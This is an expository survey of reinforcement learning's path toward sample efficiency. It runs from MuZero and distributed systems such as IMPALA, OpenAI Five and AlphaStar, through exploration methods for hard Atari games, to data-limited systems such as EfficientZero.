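MuZero examines a sequence of three joystick movements by applying the representation function once and the dynamics function three times, then using the prediction function to estimate how good the outcome is. The search is otherwise much like AlphaZero's.

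During training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and runs its model forward five steps, using the actions it actually took. It adjusts all three functions together to make the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match later results, and the move probabilities match the visit counts from the search. The internal state needs to keep only what affects rewards and decisions. It can omit a decorative background, for example, because it doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

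MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, with a smaller network and no knowledge of the rules beyond which moves were legal in the current position. On 57 Atari games it reached a median human-normalised score of 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, compared with R2D2's 37.5 billion. That is 100 times the traditional budget and equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. The result shows how strong planning can make a system, but using this many frames is far from sample-efficient by Rainbow's standards.

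In a smaller experiment on *Ms. Pac-Man*, Schrittwieser and colleagues isolated the value of training on search results. They replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning version matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a much lower score.

### Fresh targets from old games

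The same paper introduced MuZero Reanalyze, a more sample-efficient variant. A stored game includes the visit counts from the search that chose each move, but an older, weaker network guided that search. Reanalyze (spelled "Reanalyse" in later papers) searches old positions again with the latest network, which improves the training targets without changing the stored observations, actions or rewards.

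DQN also recalculates its targets when it reuses a transition, but it looks only one step ahead, whereas Reanalyse runs a full search each time. Reanalyse largely avoids the usual difficulty with off-policy data, because the new search selects a move for the stored position regardless of what the old policy did there. Value targets still depend partly on the old actions, since they include the next five real rewards.

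MuZero Reanalyze used fresh move targets in 80% of updates and trained on each stored state 20 times as often as ordinary MuZero. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median score of 731%, compared with 431% for LASER, the previous best at that number of frames, which did not plan. Reanalyze made as many training updates as the 20-billion-frame version of MuZero, so it needed less experience but no less computation for learning.

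*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and varied how much experience it received while holding the total number of updates and searches constant.

| Frames per game | Median score |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1,332% |
| 200 million | 1,006% |
| 20 million | 127% |

Reducing the experience from 2 billion frames to 200 million lowered the score by only a quarter, but the next tenfold reduction lowered it by seven-eighths. Running the search again on old games could replace much of the new experience, but only up to a point. Later work, including EfficientZero, adapted the approach to much smaller amounts of experience.

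The method can also learn without new play. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on recorded DQN play, and it matched or beat the DQN policy that produced the data on 44 of 46 games. Its median score was 265% with search during play and 203% without, compared with 54% for a network trained to copy the recorded actions. Most of the benefit therefore came from using search to make training targets rather than from searching before each move.

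Even the training targets may not require a full tree search. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) used MuZero's learned model to look just one step ahead and beat the full-search method by 43% on the same kind of recorded Atari data. It reached a score of 150% in one hour, while the full-search method took 17.8 hours.

### What planning depended on

AlphaZero could search so much because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and with very little computation. At roughly 200 moves per game and about 800 simulations per move, its 21 million games involved about 3.4 trillion simulations. These don't count as samples, because the system only simulated the moves and didn't play them in a game. The sample efficiency of a planning system therefore depends partly on having a simulator whose use is left out of the sample count.

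A learned model can take the simulator's place if the environment is predictable enough. In Go, MuZero's model worked as well as the true rules, even in searches 100 times longer than those used in training. On Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and scores levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the model was less accurate than in Go. MuZero also predicts a single next state for each action, so games with chance events, such as backgammon, needed an extended version.

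Search is easier when there are few moves to consider. An Atari game has at most 18 joystick actions and Go has 362 possible moves, including passing, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. A good prior reduces the amount of search needed. MuZero learned *Ms. Pac-Man* with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight distinct actions. A later version, Sampled MuZero, handles very large sets of actions by searching only a sample of them.

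These games also provide definite results for training the value estimate, because the rules of Go determine the winner and Atari games keep score. Both players in Go can see the whole board. MuZero does not directly handle games such as poker, in which players hide information.

Even in Go, the value estimates are reliable only for the kinds of positions that arise in self-play. Researchers found a strategy, simple enough for an amateur to use, that beats KataGo by leading it into positions that never arise in its training. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (Unverzagt, 2023) reproduced the underlying problem in noughts and crosses. A MuZero-style system trained by ordinary self-play made an average of 340 bad decisions across all possible positions. When each training game began with some random play, the average fell to 0.8. Ratings based on games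 between similar systems may not reflect this weakness, because neither player is likely to steer the game into unfamiliar positions.

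## 2018–2019: Training on far more samples, from IMPALA to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

MuZero's 20 billion frames per game were part of a wider trend. Some researchers built agents that learned more from each sample, but the teams with the highest scores mostly collected more samples. Dorner finds that the largest Atari training runs grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion (47.6 years of continuous play) about five years later. That is a 450-fold increase, or a doubling about every seven months.

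Training took less time all the same, because developers ran many copies of each game at once and used more and faster processors.

| System | Date | Frames per game | Training time | Frames per second, relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days | 1 |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 217 |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 356 |
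| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours | 1,900 |

The best median score on Atari doubled about every 12 months overall, but only every 23 months among systems limited to 200 million frames. Dorner infers that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per sample. Both trend lines are based on few data points, so the split is approximate.

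### Playing and learning on separate machines

In A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a 2016 DeepMind method, each of many workers plays its own copy of a game, calculates how the network should change, and sends that change to a central server. A variant called batched A2C advances all the copies together and processes them as one batch. This suits a graphics processor (GPU), but every step has to wait for the slowest copy. The wait is short on Atari but can be long in 3D environments, where some steps take much longer to simulate than others.

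Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, gave the two jobs to different machines. Their system has many actors, which play, and one or more learners, which train the network:

1. An actor copies the latest policy from the learner.
2. It plays a fixed number of steps with that copy and records the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability the policy gave each action.
3. It puts the record in a queue and starts again.
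4. Meanwhile the learner takes batches of records from the queue and updates the network, without waiting for any particular actor.

IMPALA processed 250,000 frames per second, or 21 billion a day, using 500 CPU cores for the actors and a single GPU for the learner. A 200-million-frame Atari run with a small network took less than an hour.

This design creates policy lag, because the learner keeps updating the network while an actor plays and while the record waits in the queue. Asynchronous training systems for language models have to manage the same lag. One example is *PipelineRL* (2025), which cites IMPALA.

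### The V-trace correction

Rainbow's n-step returns made no correction for actions that an older policy chose. IMPALA makes one, with a method called V-trace. Let μ be the actor's older policy and π the learner's current one. The training target for the value of state s₀ is

v₀ = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ (c₀c₁…cₜ₋₁) ρₜ [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The sum runs over the n recorded steps, starting at t = 0, where the product of c's is 1. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error at step t. The weights ρ and c are both importance ratios with an upper limit:

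ρₜ = min(ρ̄, π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ))

cₜ = min(c̄, π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ))

If the two policies are identical and the limits are at least 1, every weight is 1 and the target is the ordinary n-step return.

The limit ρ̄ makes the network learn the values of a policy somewhere between the actor's and the current one. Without the limit, it would learn the current policy's values. Suppose the actor moved left 20% of the time and the current policy does so 60% of the time. Without a limit, each recorded move to the left would count three times, which makes the estimates noisy when such moves are rare. If ρ̄ is 1, each counts once, and the network learns the values of a policy that moves left a third of the time. These estimates are less noisy but slightly wrong for the current policy.

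The limit c̄ controls how strongly later events affect the estimate for an earlier state. An error ten steps later is multiplied by ten ratios. If each were 1.5, the product would be about 58 without the limit, but setting c̄ to 1 keeps it from exceeding 1. The product can still shrink. After five actions that the current policy is half as likely to take as the policy that generated the data, it is about 0.03, so the learner mostly ignores what happened next. Changing c̄ affects how quickly the value estimates converge, but not the values they converge to.

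Espeholt and colleagues set both limits to 1 and tested V-trace on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment. In half the tests, they increased the lag by drawing 50% of each batch from a replay buffer.

| Task | No correction | V-trace | No correction, with replay | V-trace, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 40.3 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 47.1 |
| Keys and doors | 29.1 | 32.9 | 21.1 | 35.8 |
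| Laser tag | 5.0 | 31.3 | 2.8 | 34.5 |
| Finding goals in a maze | 94.9 | 229.2 | 85.0 | 250.8 |
| Collecting fruit | 16.1 | 43.8 | 11.2 | 46.9 |

Replay raised every score when V-trace was used and lowered every score when no correction was used. A simpler method, which applies the ratio when updating the policy but leaves the value targets uncorrected, did better than V-trace on the water maze but, with replay, worse on the other four tasks. Each score is the average of a method's best three settings out of 24, so it reflects performance when well tuned.

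### More actors on Atari

Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, applied the same division of labour to the DQN family. Their system, Ape-X, used 360 actors to fill one shared replay buffer. It reached a median score of 434%, less than double Rainbow's 223%, using 114 times as many frames. R2D2, from Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, added a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, and quadrupled the previous best result on Atari. SEED RL, from Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues (2019), moved the policy network from the actors to central processors, so the actors only had to run the game. According to *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this cut costs by 40% to 80%.

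Ape-X improved with more actors even when the learner made no extra updates. Horgan and colleagues raised the number of actors from 8 to 256 on six games, and scores rose consistently. The gain could have come from fresher data, since more actors replace the buffer's contents faster. To test this, they ran 32 actors and stored each transition eight times, which replaced the contents as fast as 256 actors would. Scores were lower than with 256 actors, so freshness alone did not explain the gain. Horgan and colleagues attributed much of the gain to better exploration and less overfitting.

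At full scale, the Ape-X actors produced about 12,500 transitions per second and the learner trained on about 9,700. Each transition was therefore used less than once on average, compared with eight times in DQN. Horgan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not directly apply to problems where data is hard to collect.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play it. At each step the system chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero.

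OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with PPO, an existing on-policy method, without using human games. The policy played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, so that it would not lose the ability to beat earlier strategies. It earned rewards for winning and for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. Its network had about 159 million weights, and each update used a batch of one to three million timesteps. By the time of its match against the world champions, the learning updates had used 770 petaflop/s-days (days of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), or about 6.7 × 10²² operations, not counting the computation needed to play the games.

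In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the champions, Team OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding games the humans abandoned. The system played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts handled some decisions, such as which items to buy.

OpenAI changed the game version, the inputs or the network more than twenty times during the ten months. Engineers transferred the trained weights to each new setup instead of restarting training, using a method they called surgery, which preserved the system's behaviour. For example, the weights attached to a new input started at zero, so the input had no effect until training changed those weights.

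OpenAI later trained a new network from scratch in the final setup, in a run called Rerun. It took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original computation, and the new network won over 98% of games against the original. Rerun needed less computation because it started with the settings, inputs and network design that the longer run had helped to find, and it never had to adapt to a changing game. The reduction did not come from a better learning algorithm, so treating the two runs as successive algorithms would wrongly suggest a fivefold algorithmic gain in compute efficiency within months.

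Rerun still trained on about 1.8 trillion timesteps, as many as one team would experience in roughly 7,000 years of continuous play. That total comes from about 56,000 versions of the network, each the result of 32 updates on batches of 983,040 timesteps.

### Tests of stale and reused data

Early in the project, the machines that played Dota finished a whole game before sending any data to the learner. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and training on it was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 256 timesteps, about 34 seconds of game time, and fetched new weights about once a minute.

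Berner and colleagues measured the effect of lag in runs of about a week, using batches an eighth the size of Rerun's. Adding a lag of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a project that lasted months, slowed learning significantly. A synchronous run, which eliminated lag by using only data from the current policy, needed about as many updates as the normal system but took nearly three times as long to reach the same rating.

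The OpenAI Five team also tested sample reuse by varying the number of machines that played the game while holding the number that learned constant. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the usual number of playing machines, the average sample was used about 6.3 times, and the policy's skill rating stalled below 75, compared with about 105 for a simple scripted bot. The best result came from using the average sample only 0.57 times, which required almost twice as much data as the learner used. The learner drew samples at random, so even at an average of one use it drew some samples twice and others never, and producing extra data made these repeats rarer.

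These slowdowns are measured in updates, not samples. When each sample was used twice, each update needed half as much new play, so doubling the number of updates kept the total amount of play about the same. Reuse at that level therefore saved few samples, if any, and doubled the computation spent on learning. Part of the slowdown may have come from less varied data, since fewer machines played fewer games at once.

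The result is specific to this system, since PPO and SAC both reuse data much more heavily on smaller tasks. Berner and colleagues see the need for fresh data as a sign of how sample-inefficient their methods were, and suggest that algorithms more tolerant of off-policy data might do much better.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is another strategy game with hidden information, in which each player builds an economy and an army. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human games, an early case of starting RL from a network that already had some skill. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II* describes how AlphaStar then trained in a league of agents with different strategies.

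A league helps because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A system that plays only against its latest self may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and end up back at rock. AlphaStar's league kept many strategies in play and trained some agents specifically to beat certain others. According to Berner and colleagues, statistics from human games, such as the order in which players put up buildings, also continued to guide the agents during RL. During training, AlphaStar's value function had access to the whole game, including information hidden from the policy, which made learning more effective.

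In the preliminary version of AlphaStar, from January 2019, each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days. The final version reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the final version as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

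### Why using more samples made sense

Simulated experience had become very cheap. Dorner cites $25 per billion frames for SEED RL in DeepMind Lab. At that rate, DQN's 200 million frames would cost $5, and the 90 billion frames used in the largest Atari runs would cost $2,250. A physical robot could not collect the equivalent 47.6 years of experience for anything like that price.

Dota 2 was more expensive to simulate. Learning updates, running the policy and running the game each accounted for about 30% of OpenAI's training costs. Even so, reusing data would not have saved money. Suppose one version of the network costs 30 units for learning and 60 for play, which includes running both the policy and the game. Using every sample twice halves the cost of play, so a version costs 60 units instead of 90. But if training then needs twice as many versions, the total cost rises by a third and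 the run takes twice as long.

OpenAI also used extra samples to save time. In the small-scale tests, a batch eight times larger needed about 40% as many updates to reach the same skill level, so it used about 3.2 times as many samples. Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch. They suspect that large batches waste fewer samples later in training, when the problem is harder.

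Fan (2021) criticized this trend in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, arguing that researchers should seek record scores within 200 million frames because ever-larger training runs make RL harder to apply in the real world. Fan calculated that one system's 100 billion frames amounted to 52.7 years of play, longer than Atari games had existed.

But the large runs produced OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which beat expert humans at long games with hidden information and thousands of possible actions. No sample-efficient method of the time had been shown to do this. Rainbow had succeeded on single Atari games and SAC on simulated robots, and MuZero could not directly handle hidden information. OpenAI Five could also learn from distant consequences. When OpenAI resumed training with more weight on rewards six to twelve minutes ahead, the system won more often than it did with a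 three-minute horizon.

High throughput also made it practical to train one network on many tasks. On 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, with each task's score capped at 100% of human performance, a single IMPALA network averaged 46.5%, while separate networks for each task averaged 44.5%. The single network learned some tasks better because it had also trained on the others.

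## 2016–2022: Games where reward is hard to find

Some Atari games remained unsolved even with more samples and better planning. MuZero had a median score of about twenty times the human level, but it scored below the human baseline on six of the 57 games and did no better than random play on *Venture*. The median doesn't reflect such failures, and Dorner notes that the main advances of 2020 concerned the hardest games rather than the median score.

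### The first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*

The best-known of these games is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores 24 rooms full of traps. The player earns no points until they collect a key in the first room. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), reaching the key requires the player to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames.

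Random exploration fails in these games because the chance of reaching a reward is the product of the chances of passing each obstacle, as in Schaul and colleagues' artificial task. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. At that rate, DQN's buffer of a million transitions would hold about two rewards, and DQN would train on each in about eight of the 250,000 updates it made before that reward left the buffer.

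Some games also have misleading rewards. In *Pitfall!*, many actions, such as hitting an enemy, lead to small penalties. Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* explains that most algorithms therefore learn to stand still and never find the treasure.

### Paying for novelty

One remedy is to add a bonus to the game's own reward whenever the system reaches an unfamiliar state. If a game has few enough states, a program can count visits to each and shrink the bonus as the count grows. But in Atari games the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count would be zero.

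Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after training on it once more. If the model behaved like a simple tally, with N sightings out of n, then ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

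N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ is 0.02 and ρ′ is 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. A familiar screen barely changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ and N is large. Similar screens share probability, so a room remains familiar when an enemy in it has moved slightly. The bonus is

0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.035 after two visits and 0.005 after a hundred.

With this bonus, a version of Double DQN learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half of DQN's budget.

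*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (OpenAI, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which measures novelty by prediction error. RND trains a predictor network to reproduce the output of a target network, whose random weights never change, on the screens the system has seen. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, so it is small for screens like those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

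OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* reports that random network distillation (RND), which used no human demonstrations, was the first method to exceed average human performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* and occasionally found all 24 rooms. One weakness, according to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), is that RND's predictor eventually becomes accurate even on screens it has rarely seen, so the exploration bonus disappears.

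### Bonuses on the other games

RND's record used a different learning algorithm from the pseudo-count result and about twenty times as many frames (1.97 billion). *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) removed these differences by adding each bonus to the same Rainbow system and training it for 200 million frames per game.

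On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and two versions of the older pseudo-count method all averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ordinary random exploration. RND did no better than the older method, which suggests that much of the apparent progress between 2016 and 2018 came from longer training and stronger learning algorithms.

On six other Atari games with a reputation for hard exploration and rare rewards, exploration bonuses did about as well as taking occasional random actions. On *Gravitar* they did worse. After 50 million frames, agents that explored randomly averaged 1,148 points, while agents using the bonuses averaged between 636 and 991. Across all 60 games in the study, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by roughly as much. Rainbow's noisy networks, which involve no bonus, gave the most consistent improvement.

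Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. The first was tuning, since researchers usually tune bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The team retuned two of them on five easier games, but this brought no general improvement. The second was that training was too short. Among the hard games, extending training to a billion frames clearly helped only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and only with RND.

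Prioritised replay may already provide some of the benefit of an exploration bonus. If the system finds a rare reward once, it can replay that transition many times without revisiting the place. The six games were also called "hard" only because DQN had failed at them, and Rainbow is a better learner than DQN.

The study tested novelty bonuses in a plain form, so it does not show that they are useless. In an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that they left out techniques critical to RND's published score. They also used the same bonus size for every game, although some games need far more exploration than others.

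### Returning to saved states

A bonus also fades at places the system has visited but not explored beyond. If it passes a door on the way to somewhere else, the area around the door soon loses its novelty, and nothing draws the system back. Go-Explore, which Uber researchers announced in 2018, keeps a list of such places:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image, so that similar screens count as one place, and saves the state of the game the first time it reaches each place.
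2. It picks a saved place, favouring those it has seldom picked before.
3. It restores the game to that exact state.
4. It takes random actions from there and saves any new places it finds, or any better route to an old one.

This search finds action sequences that score well but may fail if anything changes. Go-Explore therefore trains a network to achieve the same scores when the game includes some randomness.

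Restoring a state saves samples because the system doesn't have to play its way back to it. A policy that survives each room 90% of the time gets through ten rooms in a row on only 35% of attempts, and the steps taken in every attempt count as samples.

Salimans and Chen had used restored states differently. They recorded one human game of *Montezuma's Revenge* and started training near the end of it. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the human's score from that point, they moved the start a little earlier, and they repeated this until the system could play from the beginning. At each stage, the system had only a short new stretch to learn. In the artificial task where only n right actions in a row earn a reward, this reduced the required experience from exponential in n to roughly n². For n = 16, ignoring constant factors, that is a reduction from 65,536 to 256.

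Their system scored 74,500, slightly more than the 71,500 in the recording. Training took about 50 billion frames, so the system was not sample-efficient overall. It also depended on the game behaving predictably. When the game randomly repeated a quarter of the actions, the average score fell to 10,000. The method worked much worse on *Gravitar* and *Pitfall!*.

Both methods need an environment that can return to an exact earlier state. An Atari emulator can do this easily, but a physical robot cannot. A language model's unfinished answer is also easy to restore because it is only text. A 2021 version of Go-Explore avoided this requirement by training a policy to travel back to saved places, which takes additional samples. The coarse images are another limitation because they suit Atari's simple graphics. Fan adds that Go-Explore does poorly on many ordinary games, including *Breakout* and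 *Boxing*.

### From Never Give Up to Agent57

To make novelty bonuses work across the whole suite, DeepMind's *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) introduced a bonus with two parts. The first part is large when the current screen is unlike any earlier screen in the same episode. The memory of earlier screens is cleared at the start of each episode, so a room the system has visited many times before can earn a bonus again. The second part is an RND signal that multiplies the first by between 1 and 5. Because the multiplier never falls below 1, the bonus remains after the RND signal has faded.

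Never Give Up trains a family of 32 policies in one network. Policy j learns from the reward

game reward + βⱼ × bonus

where βⱼ is zero for a policy that cares only about points and larger for more exploratory ones. Each policy also has its own discount factor γ. All 32 share what they learn, so exploratory play can help the policy that aims for points. The weakness was that the system gave every policy equal playing time, whether or not a game needed exploration. It beat the human baseline on 51 games, no more than MuZero, though not the same 51.

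*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) uses a bandit algorithm to choose among the policies. At the start of each episode (one play of a game), the algorithm usually picks from the policies that have earned the most points, but sometimes tries others in case they are better. It considers only the last 160 episodes because the best choice changes during training. On some games, Agent57 began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that aimed for points.

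The other main change was to estimate future points and future bonuses with separate networks. Suppose a system must find a coin in a room, and the game ends when it does. A policy that maximizes points should go straight to the coin, while the most exploratory policy should avoid it and visit every other square. A single network had difficulty learning such different estimates. Removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowered its score on ten difficult games by more than 20%.

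Agent57 was the first system to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. It passed the baseline on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but the last, *Skiing*, took 78 billion frames, or 41 years of play.

*Skiing* is hard for a different reason from *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the player gets a five-second penalty for each missed gate but receives the whole reward at the end of the run. With the usual discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.004% of its value, so the agent learns little from early mistakes. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases this to 90%, but it made training unstable on many other games. The bandit let Agent57 use the higher value only where it helped.

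With an added bandit that chose only among discount factors, and no novelty bonus, the older R2D2 system beat the human baseline on 54 games, up from 52. Part of the apparent exploration problem was therefore difficulty learning from delayed rewards.

### MEME's 200-fold reduction

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) modified Agent57 to learn from less experience. The resulting agent, MEME, beat the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play, while Agent57 needed 78 billion frames.

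| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion | MEME, 200 million | MEME, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 200 | 8,666 | 2,863 | 12,437 |
| *Pitfall!* | 274 | 13,655 | 574 | 46,735 |
| *Private Eye* | 5,728 | 79,348 | 64,145 | 100,799 |
| *Skiing* | −25,261 | −4,289 | −3,402 | −3,273 |
| *Solaris* | 2,968 | 39,844 | 13,515 | 28,176 |

MEME kept the bonus from Never Give Up almost unchanged. The improvement came from learning faster from what exploration found.

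The change whose removal hurt MEME's performance most concerned the target network, the slowly updated copy that DQN introduced for stability. When targets come from this copy, information about a rare reward can spread to earlier states only as fast as the copy updates. MEME computes targets with the current network instead. To prevent runaway estimates, it skips an update if the current estimate is already too far from the copy's and the update would push it further away. For example, if the copy values an action at 10, the permitted distance is 2, and the current network's estimate is 13, MEME ignores a target of 15 but accepts a target of 11.

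Several other changes helped MEME get more from each stored step:

- Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced a piece of experience. MEME trains all of its policies, now 16, on every piece.
- Agent57's correction for off-policy data often discarded later rewards as soon as a stored action differed from the current policy's choice. MEME keeps using them if the stored action looks nearly as good, which helped most when rewards were rare.
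- MEME replays each stored sequence six times on average, more than Agent57 did. Raising the figure from three to six helped considerably, but raising it to ten added little.
- A deeper network, shared between the estimates of points and bonuses, replaced Agent57's two separate ones. MEME also rescales errors so that policies with large values do not dominate training.
- A separate output learns a smoothed version of the policy, because the action with the highest estimated value can change from one update to the next.

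Kapturowski and colleagues measured these effects on the same eight games they had used to tune MEME. These included *Skiing*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, so MEME's results on the hardest games partly reflect tuning to them.

The factor of 200 compares each system's slowest game. Agent57's slowest was *Skiing*, where MEME was 721 times faster. Across the 57 games, the median speed-up was 35-fold and the smallest was ninefold. The two papers appeared 30 months apart, so the factor of 200 implies a doubling time of about four months, and the median speed-up implies about six. Both are much shorter than Dorner's 10 to 18 months, but large gains were easier to find because Agent57's developers had pursued high scores regardless of how many samples they needed and left efficiency for later work.

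The gain also depends on the target score. After a billion frames, MEME's median was 1,185%, well below the 1,933% that Agent57 eventually reached. At 200 million frames, MEME beat the human baseline on 54 games, compared with 49 for the sample-efficient version of MuZero, but its median was lower (848% vs. 1,006%).

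## 2018–2026: Learning from very little data on Atari and in continuous control

MEME took 75 days of play to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 100,000 steps on each of 26 games, which is close to the two hours of practice the human tester had. Most of these games don't require sophisticated exploration or a long memory, so scores mainly reflect how much a system learns from each step.

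*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives human-normalised scores for the main systems of the first three years. The last row is the paper's own system, EfficientZero.

| System | Main idea | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Practise in a learned simulation of the game | 44% | 14% |
| Retuned Rainbow | Change the settings of an existing method | 26% | 20% |
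| DrQ | Randomly alter the stored images | 36% | 27% |
| SPR | Predict the network's own future representations | 70% | 42% |
| MuZero | Search with a learned model | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | MuZero with three changes | 194% | 109% |

### Retuning, altered images and extra predictions

SimPLe, the system released with the benchmark in 2019, learned to predict the next screen from recent screens and the player's action. PPO then trained a policy in this simulated game, which used no real steps.

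SimPLe's developers compared it with Rainbow, whose settings suited runs 500 times longer. Two research groups soon retuned Rainbow for short runs and got comparable results without a learned model. One version, Data-Efficient Rainbow, raises the replay ratio from 0.25 to 1. The other, shown in the table, has a higher median than SimPLe but a lower mean. Much of the apparent benefit of the learned simulation had therefore come from comparing it with a baseline poorly tuned for short runs.

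DrQ made small random changes to the stored images, such as shifting them by a few pixels, so that a network training on the same few screens many times would find it harder to memorise them. DrQ's developers reported a median score 82% higher than that of Data-Efficient Rainbow, but they did not test the plain duelling network on which they had built DrQ. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, ran that network with DrQ's settings and found that DrQ's advantage over it was only 11%. The duelling network also did 15% better than a later reimplementation of DrQ.

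SPR (self-predictive representations) added a second training task to Rainbow. The network uses the current screen and the next few actions to predict its own internal representation of the screens that follow. This lets it learn from every step of play, even in games where rewards are rare.

### EfficientZero

MuZero's median of 23% was only slightly better than retuned Rainbow's, so search alone did not help much when data was scarce. Ye and colleagues started from MuZero Reanalyze, the variant that searches old positions again, and identified three problems.

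The first problem was that MuZero trains its model only on rewards, values and move probabilities, which are too few and too noisy with 100,000 steps. EfficientZero adds a self-supervised consistency loss, closely related to SPR. It runs the real next screen through the representation function and trains the dynamics function to predict the resulting state, which it treats as a fixed target.

The model repeats this for five steps ahead. Each target contains at least several hundred numbers, while a reward is a single number. To see what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the screen from the predicted states. This network could redraw the basic picture only when the model had trained with the consistency loss.

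The second problem was the timing of rewards. If the ball in *Pong* is heading past a paddle that isn't moving, the player will soon lose a point, but it is hard to say on which frame. MuZero predicts the reward at each step, and its errors accumulate as the search looks further ahead. EfficientZero instead predicts the value prefix, the sum of the rewards up to a given step, which is all the search needs. On a fixed set of *Pong* data, predicting individual rewards gave smaller errors on the training portion but much larger ones on new data five steps ahead, because the network had memorised when points were lost in the training games.

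The third problem was old data. MuZero's value target is an n-step return, so it includes rewards that an older policy collected. EfficientZero uses fewer of these rewards when the data is older. It then runs a new search with the current network from the state where those rewards end, and uses the result to estimate the rest of the return. In the game *Up'n Down*, this model-based off-policy correction reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569. The correction doubles the computation needed to reanalyse old data.

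Removing each change in turn gave these results:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88% | 34% |
| Without the value prefix | 148% | 55% |
| Without the off-policy correction | 147% | 84% |

The consistency loss matters most. Without it, EfficientZero's median is lower than SPR's, although SPR does no search at all.

The full system's exact scores are a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%. The paper's results section still contains older figures of 190.4% and 116.0%. On the same 26 games, DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% after 200 million frames, so EfficientZero came close to DQN's results with 500 times less play.

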